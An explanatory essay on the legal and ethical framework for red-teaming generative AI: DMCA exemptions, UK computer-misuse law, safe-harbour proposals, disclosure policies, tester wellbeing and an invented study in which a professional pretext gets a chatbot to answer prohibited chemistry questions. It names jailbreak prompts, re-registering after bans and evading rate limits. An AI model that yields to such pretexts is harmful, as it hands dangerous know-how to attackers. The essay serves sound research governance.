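Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. Security research already has an exemption, and in the 2024 round researchers asked for another for testing generative AI for bias, sexual content and other harmful output. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class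 4* (2024) records that the Council (an advocacy group) and academics including Longpre wanted the new exemption to cover research "not limited to security or safety".

According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), opponents called the request premature and so broad that it could extend to Blu-ray players. They also complained that its supporters had not explained which technical measures they needed to bypass. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency supported an exemption because it thought some prompts might violate section 1201 and believed researchers who said the law deterred them. The Librarian refused the request after the Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption from section 1201 would not help. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright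 Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), stressed that the refusal was not a judgement on the value of the research.

The refusal was partly good news for testers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that, in the Office's view, three common practices do not by themselves violate section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening new accounts after a ban, and bypassing limits on how fast a user can send requests. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote the article, had represented the Hacking Policy Council in the proceeding. He and his co-author acknowledge that this is not an exemption and that other methods, such as breaking encryption for research unrelated to security, may still be illegal. The Office's view also doesn't settle how a court would apply the CFAA or the company's contract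 to the same conduct.

The next round is under way. Blaze and Bellovin, in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, asked the U.S. Copyright Office to keep the exemption for security research. On 28 October 2026, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Office announced that it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, which needs further review. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Comments on new or expanded exemptions close on 22 March 2027, so AI research in general can't gain an exemption under this process before then.

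In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a program or data on a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised. Parliament passed the Act without a defence for good-faith research. A jailbreak sent through a valid account may or may not count as unauthorised access, because the company lets customers send messages but forbids some content. Written permission from the company removes most of this uncertainty.

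But a developer's permission can't make every test legal. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly asking a model for certain material can be a crime even during a test, especially if the model produces images or video. Sexual images of children are the clearest example. They want governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, protect responsible testers by law. Testers without that protection should leave guardrails against such material to organisations with legal authority to test them.

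### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise two kinds of protection to good-faith researchers. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, had investigated whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work. The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions could cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it harder to open a new account.

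Fear of a ban can also change what researchers study. According to Longpre and colleagues, some may choose milder attacks or test text instead of images, and many wait for others to go first. Some share results only with close contacts, which makes the research harder to reproduce. Much of the work concentrated on Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers can run them on their own computers without risking an account ban.

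This evidence shows that suspensions happened, but not how much research was lost. It comes largely from informal discussions among the co-authors and their colleagues. They acknowledge that the sample leaves out people who decided against doing such research, who were the most strongly deterred. On the other hand, the participants were campaigning for change and may have paid more attention to bad experiences than to uneventful ones. They also noted that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

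The first protection is a legal safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue. The company would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA and waive any conflicting terms of service. In return, researchers would stay within the agreed scope, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition is that the company is not the only judge of whether someone acted in good faith.

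The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects the researcher's account. Universities or other trusted organisations could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they grant. Or a company could offer an independent appeal after it suspends an account. Researchers need both kinds of protection, since someone who is safe from a lawsuit can still lose their account before finishing the study.

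Criminals might call themselves researchers to gain protection. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on conduct, which a court or reviewer could examine afterwards. Someone who sold dangerous answers or ignored the disclosure rules would not qualify. This answer is convincing for the legal safe harbour, because a criminal using a stolen account has little fear of a lawsuit over the terms of service and so gains almost nothing from a promise not to sue honest researchers.

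Judging good faith afterwards works less well for the technical safe harbour. If an account stays open while someone collects instructions for a weapon, that person keeps the instructions even if they are later found to have acted in bad faith. Longpre and colleagues recognise that the main difficulty is telling researchers from attackers. Approval in advance is therefore better for tests involving biological and chemical weapons, while appeals are probably enough for tests of insults or copyright violations.

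### What companies and governments have adopted

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but found its scope unclear.

Anthropic's disclosure policy, last updated in February 2025, still lacks the condition they considered most important. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to follow the policy, but it decides who qualifies "in our sole determination". The policy also excludes adversarial testing of models from its scope, so it doesn't clearly offer someone who emails Anthropic about a jailbreak the same protection as someone who reports a flaw in its website.

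Companies that want to offer more can now adopt standard wording. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that HackerOne, the bounty platform that hosted Anthropic's first trial, launched a framework in January 2026 for authorising and protecting good-faith AI research. With a shared text, companies don't each have to draft their own, and researchers can learn one set of rules. But it binds only the companies that adopt it, and those least willing to be tested have the least reason to adopt it.

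Governments have moved more slowly. HackerOne (2025) told the White House science office that the Justice Department had supported an exemption for research on bias, but that no action had yet extended legal protection to broader AI research. *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (Help Net Security, April 2026) reported that GitHub was asking developers which section 1201 issues to prioritise in the 2027 round. In Europe, *Policy Pulse* (2026) listed a Latvian consultation, open until 28 August 2026, on a legal safe harbour for security researchers. Such a safe harbour would help people who look for software flaws, but wouldn't necessarily cover someone who gets a chatbot to produce hate speech.

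### The tester's duties

A legal study can still be unethical. For ethical guidance, computer security researchers often use the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapted three principles from medical and behavioural research to computing and added a fourth, on law and the public interest. The report is useful for bypass studies because a university ethics board may decide that the many studies without human participants need no review, even though a leaked answer could hurt people outside the study.

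| Principle | What it asks | In a bypass study |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Let people make informed choices and protect those who can't | Avoid other users' data, and tell team members what they may have to read |
| Beneficence | Reduce harm and increase benefit | Collect no more harmful output than the measurement needs, and store it securely |
| Justice | Share burdens and benefits fairly | Don't give all the worst material to the most junior person |
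| Respect for law and public interest | Obey the law and be open and accountable | Check the terms, seek permission and plan disclosure before testing |

USENIX Security, a leading academic conference on computer security, requires authors to discuss the ethics of their work in their papers. Its 2025 guidelines cover disclosure of flaws, experiments on live systems and the wellbeing of the research team. Authors should think about disclosure before they start, because a team that waits until it finds something dangerous will have to negotiate with the developer while holding material that could leak.

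Under Anthropic's policy for ordinary flaws, researchers should exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove that it exists. One demonstration is usually enough. Measuring an attack success rate takes many attempts, so the equivalent duty is to decide how precise the result must be and stop testing once it reaches that precision.

### An invented study from approval to deletion

Four university researchers want to know how often a professional pretext gets a commercial chatbot to answer prohibited chemistry questions. The ethics board decides that the study needs no review because it has no human subjects. The team still asks a chemist, a lawyer and a security specialist from outside the project to review the plan.

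The lawyer finds that the terms forbid the test. The team describes the study to the developer, which gives written permission and sets aside an account for the study. Without permission, the reviewers would have restricted the team to testing an open model on the team's own computers.

Next, the team decides how many requests it needs. At 95% confidence, the number required to estimate a success rate to within a margin *m* is, in the worst case, about:

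n = 0.96 / m²

A margin of error of 10 percentage points requires 96 requests, and a margin of 5 points requires 384. The researchers choose 96 because they don't need the extra precision. The answers to 72 of these are in standard textbooks. The other 24 requests are more sensitive, and the margin for them alone is about 20 points. The reviewers accept this because a narrower margin would mean collecting a larger amount of dangerous text.

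The tool makes up to five attempts at each request and moves on after the first success, so it makes at most 480 attempts and collects at most 96 answers that the judge counts as successes. It limits the length of each answer and sends requests slowly so that the test doesn't affect the service for other users. The judge runs on the team's own computer because using a commercial judge would leave copies of the dangerous answers in a second company's logs.

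The transcripts go onto an encrypted disk with no internet connection. Only the chemist reads successful answers to the sensitive questions. Under the plan, if an answer would help someone more than the published literature does, the team must stop testing these questions and tell the developer the same day.

The team stops after 15 sensitive requests, six of which have succeeded. It leaves the nine remaining requests untested and reports the finding through an encrypted channel. Because the decision to stop depended on the answers, six out of 15 is not an unbiased estimate of the success rate, and the paper has to explain this. The textbook questions still provide a usable rate.

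The developer reports a repair after 30 days. With the developer's agreement, the team tries new wordings on the textbook questions only. The team publishes on day 90, naming the type of technique and giving the success rates and the number of attempts, but no working prompts or answers. It keeps the transcripts for another six months so that an approved specialist can check the grading, then deletes them and all backups. Deletion makes a leak less likely, but it prevents later researchers from regrading the answers and doesn't affect the copies in the developer's logs.

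### Harm to testers

People who spend their days trying to get violent, abusive or sexual material from a model may suffer psychological harm. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), by Pendse and colleagues, treats their mental health as a workplace safety issue. Content moderators also see disturbing material, but they mostly review what other people have made. A tester often has to think and write like an abuser or a terrorist, and the model produces the material in response to the tester's own words.

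Pendse and colleagues looked for protections in other professions with similar demands, including acting, mental health care, conflict photography and content moderation. Some actors, for example, have routines for leaving a role behind after a performance. A tester could write under a character's name, keep sessions short and talk with a colleague before going home. Employers can do more than individuals, for instance by paying for counselling and letting people refuse certain subjects without losing work. The argument relies on comparison with other jobs, so it gives good reasons for precautions but doesn't estimate how many testers come to harm.

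Automated tools can write most of the prompts and spare people from reading the refusals. But a human reviewer who checks only the answers that a judge marks as successful will read almost entirely harmful material. In the invented study, the chemist would read at most 24 answers. A study with 10,000 successes would need to check a sample, rotate reviewers and limit each person's hours. Software can blur images or remove their colour until a reviewer needs to see them clearly.

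Freelancers and hobbyists have less protection than salaried testers, who can ask an employer for counselling or a different task. Someone competing for a bounty may get nothing for weeks of distressing work. If an NDA covers the prompts and answers, the tester may also be unsure what they can tell a therapist. Programmes could solve this by stating in the NDA that testers may discuss the work in confidential medical care.

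### Whether vetting favours the well connected

If testers need a company's approval, those with contacts there may get it more easily. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees improved access to its programmes. Some applicants without connections heard nothing or were rejected without explanation. This impression is weak evidence of favouritism, particularly as they also thought that companies might have too many applications and too few staff to read them.

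Longpre and colleagues propose letting universities, non-profits and the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing and data with researchers, approve people instead. This would make it harder for a company to exclude its critics, though they accept that the benefit would be limited if the company chose only a few partners. It would also do little for people without an institution, who develop many of the techniques, including some that FAR.AI used in its ranking.

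The objection is a strong argument against judging people by their employer, but a much weaker one against vetting itself. A reviewer could instead assess each applicant's plan for storage, expert review and disclosure. An independent tester could submit the same plan as the university team above, but might not be able to afford a lawyer, a chemist and a secure computer. A shared service that provided these would do more to make approval fair than a promise to consider all applicants equally.

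Vetting is easier to justify for special access, such as an exemption from bans, than for a small test of ordinary insults through a normal account. Rules of conduct and a way to appeal would be enough for the small test.

Developers could measure favouritism by having a second group of reviewers assess the same applications without names or employers. Suppose a programme accepts 60 of 100 applicants from well-known institutions and 20 of 100 others, while the second group, accepting the same total number, chooses 45 and 35. The gap in acceptance rates falls from 40 percentage points to 10, which suggests that names and employers, not the quality of the plans, accounted for about three-quarters of the original gap.
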